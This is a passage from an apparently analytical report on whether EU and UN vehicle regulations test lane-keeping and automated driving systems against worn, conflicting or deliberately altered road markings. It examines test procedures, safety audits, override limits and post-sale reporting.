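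Most of the road network has markings that are neither perfect nor missing. For these conditions the Commission accepts that a system may perform less well but adds that it must not "unreasonably switch the control strategy". The regulation defines a control strategy as a way of keeping the system robust and safe under particular conditions, and such a strategy may include switching a function off or limiting it temporarily. The rule seems aimed mainly at systems that work well in test conditions but stop working elsewhere without good reason. A system that turned itself off whenever the road was damp, although it could still detect the lines, would probably violate the rule, but one that stopped correcting because spray hid the lines probably would not.

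The word "unreasonably" has no numerical threshold. For the correction function, the manufacturer must demonstrate compliance in the safety audit rather than in track tests.

This duty gives little protection against false lines, because a system that follows a false line as it would a real one has not switched its strategy. If anything, the manufacturer of a more cautious system has more to explain, since it must justify why the system stops correcting when a line looks suspicious. The definition allows such caution, so the extra explanation should not stop manufacturers from building it in.

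### What the safety audit asks

The manufacturer must describe the system and declare that its strategy will not endanger the vehicle when the system has no fault. The technical service inspects the hazard analysis and must confirm that the engineers considered situations in which a fault-free system creates a critical risk, for example through "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". A false line that the software accepts as real fits this description well, whether it is left over from roadworks or is a sticker that someone put down to mislead cars.

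The engineers must also consider "intentional modification of the system". This is the only reference to deliberate interference in the hazard analysis, and it concerns the system in the vehicle, not the road. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably leave altered roads out under this heading, but would still have to deal with them as a possible cause of wrong comprehension.

The technical service checks the manufacturer's reasoning and validation for only a selection of hazards, and it chooses which ones. If it picks a broken sensor cable and a software crash, for example, it may approve the car without discussing false lines.

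As part of the audit, the technical service tests a number of the functions that the manufacturer has described, including a case where the driver overrides the system. It also simulates a failure inside at least one electronic unit. This simulation cannot cover a false line, because a false line involves no failed unit.

The regulation limits any further tests that the technical service orders to the same two kinds. If the manufacturer has described a function that rejects implausible lines, the service could test it by driving the car over a false line. Without such a description, the service seems to have no basis for requiring this test. The test would also have no pass mark like the 0.3 metres of the track test, because the audit rules set no performance limits and the service can only compare the result with the manufacturer's description.

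### The 50-newton limit

If the system reacts to a false line, the driver's main protection is being able to override it. The force needed to override a correction must not exceed 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 5-kilogram weight. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton-metres. The system must not suddenly reduce its steering support once the driver has taken over. If it corrects by braking individual wheels, turning the steering wheel by 25 degrees or less must be enough to override it.

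The technical service measures the steering force needed to override a correction on a track with solid lines on both sides. The test driver provokes a correction and steers against it. Most drivers could manage that force, but the test driver knows when the correction will come. An ordinary driver who meets a false line has to notice the correction and decide that it is wrong before steering against it.

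A driver may have enough time to respond to a needless correction by an ELKS. The car in the earlier example has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the correction leaves it drifting at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the real line on the other side after 1.7 seconds, which is longer than the driver reaction time used in the sticker study. If that line is solid, the system may also detect it and steer back. At 1 m/s, however, the car reaches the line in 0.85 seconds, and Regulation 2021/646 does not limit how sharply a correction may move the car.

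The dashboard does little to help the driver recognise the error, because the visual signal looks the same whether the line is real or false. A single short correction must trigger this signal for at least one second. An acoustic warning is required only if a correction lasts more than ten seconds, or if the system intervenes again within three minutes while the driver does not steer.

### The marking catalogue

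The lane lines accepted for all these tests are listed in Annex 3 of UN Regulation No 130, which covers lane departure warning in buses and trucks. The annex describes the lines of individual countries by pattern and width. The Commission adopted this list for cars and vans. The technical service tests the system on one type of line from the list, and the manufacturer uses documents to show that the system can handle the others. For the warning function, the Commission added "other markings expected on EU roads" but did not define them.

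The catalogue describes lines as road authorities mean to paint them, and the good-condition rule excludes worn ones. The catalogue could help a system reject false lines, since a marking much narrower than any it lists is unlikely to be a lane line. Jing and colleagues proposed a similar check after their stickers had misled a Tesla. But the regulation uses the catalogue only to determine which lines a system must recognise, not which it must ignore. Such a check would also accept a strip of tape with the right width and pattern.

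A country whose lines are missing from the list can't rely on approved systems to detect them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2023), a page on a website that follows the drafting of vehicle regulations, Australia raised this problem at the United Nations in 2023 after studies found that warning systems in its buses and trucks were not always as effective as expected. The UN has since adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation No 130, which includes Australian markings. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R130* (2023) describes the revision as a measure for vehicles supplied to Australia.

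Other regulations borrow the list, so a change to a rule for trucks can also affect cars. A representative of OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, pointed this out during the same debate, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A regulation that refers to the list must therefore specify which edition it means.

### UN Regulation No 178

A UN regulation on ELKS in cars and vans, No 178, has also been in force since 11 January 2026. The World Forum, the UNECE body that adopts vehicle regulations, approved it in June 2025 by 37 votes to none, and countries then had six months to object (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS): Proposal for a new UN Regulation* describes the regulation as a transposition of the EU rule.

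The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025), a consultation draft that would make ELKS compulsory for new models from November 2027, reproduces the UN text in draft form. The track conditions, test speeds, drifts, 0.3-metre limit and main safety audit requirements are the same as in the EU rule. Unlike the EU rule, the UN regulation applies only if a vehicle has an ELKS, and each country decides whether to require one.

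The draft's introduction is more explicit than the EU text about how road conditions affect the system. It states that deteriorated infrastructure, among other things, can impair performance, and that real-world conditions should not trigger false warnings or steering interventions that discourage drivers from using the system. This comes closer to a requirement about false lines than anything in the EU rule, but it appears in the introduction, uses "should" and has no test attached. It also addresses the risk that drivers will switch the system off more than the risk that a false correction might cause a crash.

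Under the draft, a manufacturer must also notify the authority of every modification to an approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether to require new tests. A proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend No 178 and a dozen other regulations to add rules on software identification and software updates.

### The 2026 proposals

Within two weeks of the regulation taking effect, Australia proposed extending it. The January version of the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R178* (2026), would have required the system to correct the car's path at dashed as well as solid lines, and to respond to road edges. It would also have replaced the old marking catalogue with the revised one. The Australian Government had already reported differences between the systems on sale. Its *Emergency lane keeping systems consultation paper* cites a pilot study in which drivers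 had an adverse experience with some cars fitted with lane support.

The road-edge requirement would have mattered most where markings are degraded, because a car that recognises the edge of the asphalt does not depend on paint alone. Other delegations thought it premature. According to the session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany's representative noted that Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, planned similar tests, but that five to seven laboratories could run those on road edges they know well, whereas a regulation has to account for every kind of edge on real roads. OICA's representative replied that the Euro NCAP procedure was not yet fully developed, and Japan's representative suggested waiting for more research.

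Australia then submitted a narrower version in April and amended it in May. The requirements for dashed lines and road edges no longer appear in GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of either version, but the revised marking catalogue remains. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the May version also contains transitional provisions that run until September 2030.

As far as public records show, the World Forum has not adopted this version. In June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs still listed it as under review in the working party, one level below the World Forum. The World Forum's June session adopted 92 amendments that adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) mentions no new series for No 178. A separate supplement to No 178 was on that session's agenda, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it came from the same review for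 automated vehicles, not from the debate on markings.

Even if the World Forum adopts the May version, the track test may not change. The technical service would still need only one type of solid line in good condition, and the additional markings would mainly lengthen the list that the manufacturer must cover with documents.

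## What must continuous steering assistance pass?

Neither of the two UN regulations on continuous steering requires a test with misleading road markings. UN Regulation No 79 tests lane centring on a curve with good lines on both sides. UN Regulation No 171, on driver control assistance systems (DCAS), repeats that test, but it also requires the manufacturer to explain what happens when the system misinterprets the road, and it lets the approval authority add its own tests. An authority could therefore already test a system on altered markings under Regulation No 171.

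### Lane centring under Regulation No 79

Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment in general, classes lane centring as an automatically commanded steering function of Category B1. The text that UNECE (2019) published dates from 2018. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2021 supplement that changed the lane-centring provisions, so some details may differ in recent approvals.

Within the manufacturer's declared limits, the system must never let the car cross a lane marking. The manufacturer also declares the highest sideways acceleration the system will produce. For cars and vans, this maximum may not exceed 3 m/s², and at 100 to 130 km/h it must be at least 0.8 m/s², which at 130 km/h is enough for a curve with a radius of about 1,630 metres. The jerk, averaged over half a second, must stay within 5 m/s³, and the driver must be able to override the steering with 50 newtons, as with an ELKS.

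The technical service chooses a test curve that needs 80 to 90 per cent of the declared acceleration, and the test driver takes it at a constant speed with hands off the wheel. If the manufacturer has declared 3 m/s², a test at 100 km/h needs a radius of about 290 to 320 metres. The car passes if it crosses no marking and stays within the jerk limit.

As in the ELKS test, the surface must be flat and dry, the lines must be in good condition, and one type of line is enough. The lane must be at least 3.5 metres wide. The light need only be good enough for drivers to see and drive safely at the test speed, so a technical service could run the test at night but doesn't have to.

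This test requires much more steering than the ELKS test, where 0.42 m/s² was enough, but the camera's task is just as easy. A system passes by following the lines promptly and closely with no hands on the wheel, and it would probably respond the same way to a false line that bent as sharply.

The safety audit in the 2018 text covers how the system behaves when any individual hazard or fault affects the vehicle's control or safety. A false line might count as a hazard, but the more detailed provisions concern faults and interactions with other vehicle systems. None of them mentions a fault-free system that misinterprets its surroundings. A manufacturer seeking approval for lane centring under Regulation No 79 alone may therefore never have to address this case.

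### Strict and softer requirements in Regulation No 171

UNECE Regulation No 171 sets three degrees of obligation. Within its boundaries, the system "shall" ensure that the car does not unintentionally cross a lane marking, and a vehicle that fails this during the assessment does not comply. The system "shall aim to" detect when it has passed its boundaries, wording used where outside disturbances may prevent success. It "shall be designed to" keep its actions controllable for the driver, which an assessor can verify more easily from the design than from a test. If the system misses one of the two softer requirements, the manufacturer must show why and how the system nevertheless remains free from unreasonable risk.

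The authority bases its judgement on track and road tests, the safety audit and, once customers have the cars, the manufacturer's reports. A test on altered markings could come only from the authority's optional powers, because the compulsory tests do not include one:

| Markings | What someone must drive | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
| Lines on both sides | Base and extended tests on bends | Success in at least 90% of tests |
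| One line, or only a road edge | Extended test, if the system can use them | Whether the system goes on steering |
| Worn, wet or conflicting lines | Nothing specific, but the public road drive may include them | System boundaries, and what happens beyond them |
| Deliberately altered markings | Nothing | Risks from a wrong understanding of the surroundings, without any mention of alterations |

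### Track and road tests

The base test for lane position is again the curve test of Regulation No 79, driven with hands off the wheel at a constant speed and with "lane markings at each side". The authority then chooses a speed and radius that would require a lateral acceleration more than 0.3 m/s² above the declared maximum, so the car may be unable to hold its lane. The system must keep steering as far as it can instead of abruptly cutting its assistance. Once a front tyre starts to cross the line, it must also warn the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. A car following a false lane would probably give no such warning, just as the Camry's lane departure warning did not activate.

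Extended tests vary the speed and the curve. They include an S-bend whose tighter half has a radius of 374 metres, which requires a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² at about 120 km/h. They also use different lane boundaries, such as a road edge or a single line, where the system can handle them. The manufacturer declares whether the system keeps steering with only one line, along a road edge, or where parked cars, a kerb or construction equipment mark out the lane. A system that works on roads without any markings must robustly determine its path from other information.

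This other information could also expose a false line, since sticking tape on the road does not move the kerb. But the regulation treats it as a substitute for missing lines and does not require the system to compare it with the lines when both are present.

Unlike Regulation No 79 and the ELKS rule, the test annex of Regulation No 171 does not require lines in good condition. The text under its heading for lane markings and lane geometry specifies only the bends. The authority selects the test parameters based on the manufacturer's declaration. Under this procedure, it could therefore choose a track with worn lines if the declared boundaries include them.

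The drive on public roads is the only compulsory test in which a car is likely to meet degraded markings. The authority chooses the route, time of day and conditions, and must include situations near the system's limits, such as changes in visibility or road condition. It may record data from any channel the system uses, which could show whether the software followed the right line through roadworks. However, the regulation sets no minimum distance, and a drive in one country is enough, although roadworks lines differ between countries. The drive leaves out safety-critical situations, so nobody would lay a false line for it.

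### Two good runs in three

The technical service carries out each base test twice. If one of the two runs fails, it repeats the test once, and the car passes if that run succeeds. If a system succeeds in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is

P = p² + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

The term p² is the chance that both of the first two runs succeed. The other term is the chance that one of them fails and the third succeeds. For a system that succeeds in 70 per cent of runs, P = 0.7² × (3 − 1.4) = 0.784, or about 78 per cent.

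On its own, this would be a weak safeguard. But the manufacturer must also document that the system shows the declared behaviour in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests. The regulation does not fix the number of runs behind that figure, and the number makes a considerable difference:

| Share of runs in which the system really succeeds | Chance of passing on the track | Chance of at least 9 successes in 10 documented runs | Chance of at least 18 successes in 20 documented runs |
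|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 78% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 97% | 74% | 68% |
| 95% | 99% | 91% | 92% |

If the manufacturer reports every run honestly, the document review is much harder for an unreliable system to pass than the track test. The authority may also order further runs to confirm the declared limits.

Meeting either requirement shows little about how a system handles altered markings. The declaration for lane following covers speeds and accelerations but not the condition of the lines, so the 90 per cent could come entirely from tests on freshly painted lines. Repeated runs over one marking are also far from independent. Software that mistakes a strip of tape for a line will probably do so again on the same track in the same light, so the outcome depends much more on which marking the tester chooses than on how often the car drives over it.

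### Boundaries that the system cannot detect

The manufacturer sets the system boundaries, so it has considerable influence over which markings the system must handle. UNECE lists conditions for it to take into account, including the availability of lane markings, road edges, roadworks markings, rain, fog and light. The list does not include worn, conflicting or false lines.

When the system detects that it has passed a boundary, it must switch to stand-by, notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. This is stricter than the ELKS rule, under which a system may stop detecting a worn line without notifying the driver. But it helps only if the system can detect the boundary. If the system cannot detect a declared boundary, paragraph 5.3.5.4 requires the manufacturer to justify, to the authority's satisfaction, how the system remains safe despite this.

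A false line that misleads the car is almost by definition an undetected condition, because a system that recognised the line as false would not follow it. If the manufacturer declares that its system works only where the markings are unambiguous, a false line takes the car outside the system's boundaries without the system detecting it, and the manufacturer must give the authority a justification. If the declaration does not exclude ambiguous markings, the car is still within those boundaries, and following the false line across the real one breaks the strict rule against crossing a lane marking.

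The rules therefore make the manufacturer answerable for a false line in either case, but in practice someone has to raise the question first. Paragraph 5.3.5.4 covers only boundaries the manufacturer has declared, and the rule against crossing a marking leads to a refusal only if the car breaks it during the assessment. A manufacturer could also argue that the absence of false lines is not a boundary, since UNECE defines boundaries as verifiable or measurable limits.

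### Controllability and the steering limits

The most likely justification is that the driver will step in, which is roughly how Tesla responded to the sticker experiment. Regulation No 171 restricts this argument by requiring that the system's control actions remain controllable, including those that result from reaching a boundary, and that the design account for the driver's potential reaction time in the situation. To achieve this, the manufacturer may limit the steering output, change the car's position in the lane or monitor the driver, among other measures.

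The regulation sets neither a reaction time nor a minimum probability that the driver can prevent harm. Its limits on sideways acceleration and jerk are the same as those in Regulation No 79. The manufacturer may let sideways acceleration exceed 3 m/s² if, among other conditions, the car informs the driver and keeps to the speed limit.

These limits do not give a surprised driver enough time to react. In the earlier example, a car that kept to both limits reached the lane line after about 1.0 second. A car could depart even faster and still comply, because the jerk limit is an average over half a second. The acceleration may rise by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m/s² in that time, and in theory the whole rise could come at the start. If the acceleration jumped to 2.5 m/s² at once and to 3 m/s² half a second later, the car would cover the 0.85 metres to the line in about 0.8 seconds. No real car responds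 so abruptly, but the calculation shows that the limits, which keep the steering smooth, do not ensure that the car stays in its lane.

The driver may also have their hands off the wheel. Under the original text of Regulation No 171, the system must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 hands-free seconds, or after up to 10 if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. At 130 km/h, the car covers 180 to 360 metres in that time. Regulation No 79, in its 2018 text, allowed 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 before an audible one. The newer rule is a clear improvement, but a false lane can misdirect the car in about a second.

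As part of the audit, the authority must check a number of scenarios that are critical to whether the driver can control the car at the system's boundaries. UNECE's examples include an object that is difficult to detect. An authority is free to choose a false line as one of these scenarios.

### How far the existing audit reaches

The audit annex comes closest to covering altered markings. Like the audit in the ELKS rule, its paragraph 3.4.4 covers "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment" by a fault-free system. It adds cyber-attacks that affect vehicle safety. The authority does not need to decide here whether tape on a road is a cyber-attack, a question that also arises in the separate cybersecurity approval, because a false line causes a wrong understanding of the road whoever put it there.

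The manufacturer must also maintain effective communication between its departments for functional and operational safety and for cybersecurity. Altered markings could easily go unaddressed, since safety engineers may consider them an attack and security engineers may consider them a property of the road.

Unlike the ELKS rule, Regulation No 171 provides both a legal basis and a pass mark for a test with a false line. The tests in its Annex 4 are a minimum, and the authority may run more and compare the results with the regulation's requirements or the contents of the audit. For example, it could lay marking tape on a closed track so that the tape veers away from the real edge line, let the car drive along it, and apply the existing requirement that the car must not unintentionally cross a real line.

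The manufacturer might object that the tape lies outside the declared boundaries. The authority could then ask for the justification under paragraph 5.3.5.4 and use the test to judge it. If the car crossed the line before an unprepared driver could have reacted, the claim that the driver keeps control would be hard to defend.

Simulation would let the authority test many more alterations. Regulation No 171 permits it, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to set up on a track, if the manufacturer shows that the simulation agrees with physical tests. The regulation defines both closed-loop and open-loop testing but requires neither. Open-loop testing could provide weaker evidence because it plays back a fixed recording, so the software receives the same images however it steers. It would miss the gradual drift that the dirt-like patch relied on.

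These powers are optional, which is their main weakness. As with an ELKS, the authority can approve a system without asking about false lines, and other countries must accept that approval. A manufacturer that expected an unusual test in one country could therefore apply in another. Because the detailed hazard analysis is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether an authority has ever raised the matter. The clause gives a willing authority enough basis to ask about false lines, but it does not ensure that two authorities would examine the same system in the same way.

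### Reports after sale

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical of any collision in which the system was on, or had been on within the previous five seconds, if someone needed medical assistance or a safety device such as an airbag deployed. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system was involved. If the system was probably one of the causes, the manufacturer must tell the authority what it intends to change.

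At least once a year, the manufacturer also reports totals, including the known collisions of this kind, the distance driven with the system active, and how often the system switched itself off because of a failure or because it had passed a boundary.

Such reports might reveal a stretch of road where old and new lines conflict, but only after serious crashes. If a car follows a false line into an empty lane and the driver steers back, there is nothing to report, because there was no collision and the system did not switch itself off. The annual total for passed boundaries does not separate lost markings from other causes. The regulation also does not require the manufacturer to examine the road surface after a crash, although a sticker there might be the only evidence of a deliberate alteration.

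GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) describes a supplement, adopted by the World Forum, with guidance for authorities on sharing information about incidents through a common database. This makes it more likely that authorities will notice similar crashes in different countries. However, the annual reports continue only until production ends, according to a German request for guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and many of the cars will be in use for years after that. Germany also asked what should happen if a manufacturer stops operating and can no longer meet its obligations.

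### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

Regulation No 171 is changing quickly, mainly to allow more kinds of assistance. The first major revision, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025).

| Amendment | Main changes for boundaries and supervision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 01 series | Further uses, including hands-off driving on highways | In force |
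| 02 series | Manoeuvres that the system starts itself outside highways and during hands-off driving; closer driver monitoring | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| Draft supplement to the original text | Response to a detected boundary; tests whose results vary between runs | Sent to the World Forum for a vote in November 2026 |
| Draft supplement to the 01 series | Response to a detected boundary; hands-off driving on more roads | Sent to the World Forum for a vote in November 2026 |

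The two draft supplements revise the paragraph on what the system does at a boundary. In the version for the 01 series, the system would have to leave active mode unless it is responding to an unavailable driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Neither summary includes a change to paragraph 5.3.5.4. The drafts would therefore clarify what happens when the system detects that it has lost the lane, but not what happens when it follows a false one.

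According to GlobalAutoRegs, the supplement to the original text would also add a paragraph on test outcomes that are not repeatable. This matters for the two-in-three rule because software based on neural networks may behave differently in successive runs.

The changes to hands-off driving matter more when road markings mislead a car. Under the draft for the 01 series, the system would not have to ask the driver to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These roads need at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. The system would have to verify these features for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds, and ask the driver to hold the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a road ends. The summary lists no condition on the state of the markings. The barrier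 would reduce the danger of a swerve into oncoming traffic, but a driver with hands off the wheel needs extra time to grip it before correcting any other swerve.

When the working party under the World Forum discussed the 02 series in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that the extensions might bring DCAS too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them. The chair of the task force that drafts the amendments replied that each new series adds uses and does not correct safety deficiencies.

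The task force has since paused its work until it receives concrete proposals, so a government or manufacturer that wanted a rule on misleading markings could propose one. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the proposals from spring 2026 mention bicycles, parking, software updates and driver monitoring, but not worn, conflicting or altered markings.

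## What do the rules for automated driving add?

While an automated driving system (ADS) is driving, the person behind the wheel may look away from the road, and some vehicles have no driver at all. A manufacturer can therefore no longer answer a question about false lines by saying that the driver will deal with them.

| Rules | Vehicles covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 157 | Automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between the two directions | In force |
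| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No 185 | Vehicles with any ADS | Countries can object until late January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No 26 | Vehicles with any ADS | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides whether to apply it |

### Lane keeping under Regulation No 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. While active, the system must manage all situations and must not unintentionally cross any lane marking.

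Where the regulation sets no specific figure, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a demanding standard for most deliberate alterations, because whoever makes them chooses patterns that people overlook. A driver who doesn't notice a dirt-like patch stays in the lane, so a system that swerves has done worse. The standard is less demanding for old lines left beside new ones, because these can confuse careful drivers too.

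On the track, the technical service must test lane keeping across the system's range of speeds and curves. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the test lasts at least five minutes, which is 5 kilometres at full speed. During the test, a car ahead swerves within the lane and another drives close alongside. The procedure doesn't specify the condition of the lines, only that the driver must be able to switch the system on. A technical service could therefore choose worn lines but doesn't have to.

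This procedure, unlike the one for emergency lane-keeping systems, tests whether the system ignores something harmless. The car approaches an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, and must not brake harder than 5 m/s². The annex contains no similar test for steering, which would place a false line in the car's path.

Degraded markings appear in a separate list of situations that the authority must assess if it considers this justified. The examples include "faded/erased/hidden lane markings" and a fork in the motorway. This goes further than the other regulations, whose test procedures don't mention worn lines. But the assessment can consist of documents or a simulation, and the list doesn't mention conflicting or false lines.

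The drive on public roads includes at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the system also works in free-flowing traffic, ten hours there. The authority can end the drive after 16 hours if the car has met every mandatory situation. The testers record the car's distance from the markings. They also examine any stretch where the system left its permitted conditions without ending its operation correctly, which could reveal that it had followed the wrong line. However, roadworks are only a recommended part of the drive. If the car meets none, the manufacturer can submit documents instead, with the authority's agreement.

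### What the sensors must detect

The sensors must be able to determine the course of the road, the lane markings and the traffic, across the car's own lane and the lanes beside it, up to a range the manufacturer declares. This range must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h and 150 metres for one that reaches 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in about four seconds, which would give the software time to compare a suspicious line with the rest of the road. But the technical service checks the range only with targets that represent road users, such as motorcycles and pedestrians, and the rules don't require anyone to measure how far ahead or how correctly the system detects markings.

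Paragraph 7.1.8 comes closest to a rule about false lines: "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." The manufacturer must describe its design strategies for this and demonstrate their safety to the technical service.

How much the paragraph requires depends on the word "single", which the regulation doesn't define. If it means an error in one image, software that tracks lines over several images is probably enough. If it means an error by one type of sensor, a false line that misleads only the cameras must not cause a hazard, and the system would need another source of information about the lane, such as lidar or a map. An authority could insist on the second reading, which would give substantial protection, but its case would be weaker than if the paragraph used "shall", as most other duties do, instead of "should".

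### Critical scenarios that vary the traffic

Annex 3 gives guidance on three critical scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The scenarios vary the speeds, distances and movements of the vehicles. Factors that affect what the sensors can perceive appear only in a list of parameters that testers could add, which includes the weather, the light, the state of the road, and the type, colour, width and visibility of the lane markings. If testers added a faded line to a cut-in scenario, the hazard under test would still be the cut-in.

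The annex also contains two models of a careful driver, which help decide which collisions a system must avoid. In the first, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, and the car starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. In the second, the driver anticipates the risk and brakes in proportion to it. Both drivers respond only by braking, so the models don't cover how a careful driver would steer where the markings are misleading. The general standard still applies to false lines, but the regulation gives no numerical criteria for it.

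### Handing over to the driver

When the system recognises that it cannot continue, it must issue a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. The regulation lists roadworks and missing lane markings among the events that may require one. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts to do so, except after a severe failure, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

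At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car can travel a long way in that time:

1. In ten seconds at constant speed, it covers 36.1 × 10 = 361 metres.
2. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres.

The system therefore has to keep the car on a safe path for about 520 metres and 19 seconds, unless it slows down earlier, which the regulation allows. If the markings are not visible when it stops the car, it must follow an appropriate path based on the surrounding traffic and the road infrastructure, so the manufacturer has to give it some way of finding its path without markings. As under Regulation No 171, the system does not have to check visible markings against the traffic and infrastructure.

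The handover protects against a lost line much better than against a false one, because a false line that the software accepts does not trigger a demand for the driver to take over. The driver can still override the system by steering, but the force and duration needed must be high enough to prevent accidental override and must vary with criteria such as whether the driver is attentive. A driver who has only just looked up may have to steer harder or longer than one who was watching the road.

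The car's data recorder may not show why such an event happened. It must log events such as takeovers, transition demands, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, but the minimum list does not include the lane lines the software detected.

### Misleading roads in the safety audit

The audit annex of Regulation No 157 lists more causes of error than the audit annex for emergency lane-keeping systems. It requires the manufacturer to control risks from false or missed detections and from disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows, sunlight and infrastructure. This covers old roadworks lines, stickers and strips of shaped sunlight. The only deliberate acts it lists are tampering with the system and cyber-attacks, and it doesn't mention deliberate changes to the road.

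The manufacturer must also show that the system adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The two comparisons can give opposite results for altered markings. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million kilometres and the system has 0.5, not counting crashes at altered markings. If the system meets one altered marking every 100 million kilometres and crashes each time, its rate rises by 0.01 to 0.51, still about half the human rate. In the altered scene, however, the system crashes every time, while a careful driver almost never would.

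The second comparison would therefore expose the weakness, but only if the scenario is on the list. The authority assesses how the manufacturer selected its scenarios and spot-checks selected hazards. As under Regulation No 171, it may add a test with a false line but doesn't have to.

### Fully automated vehicles in the EU

The European Union relies on Regulation No 157 for automated vehicles that still need a driver and wrote its own rules for those that don't. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for the driving systems of these driverless vehicles in Annex II. Annex III sets scenarios for assessing the systems, including turning and crossing in traffic.

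The EU's special approval scheme for automated vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited registrations for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. The amendment adds an annex with scenarios for this use and makes only small changes to Annex III.

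In one of the new scenarios, testers place an object in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The object represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The car must stop in front of it and continue once the path is clear. In other new scenarios, a person or vehicle crosses the car's path, or another driver has right of way. These scenarios vary objects and traffic, and the performance requirements for valet parking do not mention lane markings.

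One requirement for valet parking systems is relevant to interference with the surroundings. These systems may use infrastructure outside the car, including markers that help them locate themselves. If a system relies on external information, the "availability, compatibility and security" of that information must be ensured, and the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance. This rule might cover a marker that a vandal had moved or covered, although the drafters may have been thinking of data sent to the car by radio. Regulation No 157 has no comparable requirement for painted lines, on which a lane-keeping system may rely just as heavily.

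The Commission also left the pass and fail criteria for valet parking to the approval authority, which must base them on the annexes. The authority can request further scenarios within the system's operating conditions, so it could ask for one with a misplaced marker.

### The UN rules of June 2026

According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), UNECE adopted the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the companion UN regulation, No 185, on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

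There are two texts, a UN regulation and a global regulation, because countries belong to two different agreements. Countries that apply the UN regulation will recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves how to use it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Members of the agreement behind the global regulation are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it, and to explain in writing if they cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The new UN regulation does not itself permit driverless cars on public roads. States have to issue national approvals for that, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework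 for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the four main parts of the global regulation, which has the same technical basis as the UN regulation:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, a set of documented processes for identifying and controlling risks.
- It validates the vehicle by simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It presents a safety case.
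- It monitors the vehicles after sale and reports safety problems.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a false line, the claim might be that no marking within the operating conditions makes the vehicle leave its lane unintentionally. The argument might be that the software follows a line only if lidar or a map confirms the position of the lane. The evidence would be test drives over many kinds of false line, including some with the lidar blocked or the map out of date. An assessor can challenge any of the three parts, for example by asking what happens where there is neither a kerb nor a map.

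According to Inside Global Tech, the overall claim is that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The authority reviews the case and checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. It may also run confirmatory tests. These may be virtual and may take place inside, at the edge of or outside the system's operating conditions, according to summaries of the draft guidance by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Authorities could therefore test how a car behaves on ambiguous markings that the manufacturer has excluded from those conditions but the car cannot recognise.

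The published summaries of both regulations and the guidance mention neither lane markings nor deliberate changes to the road. That is weak evidence about the full texts, because summaries this short would probably leave out such details. GlobalAutoRegs' session report *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a table in Annex 5 of the UN regulation that covers the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The table concerns what moves on the road, much like the critical scenarios in Regulation No 157.

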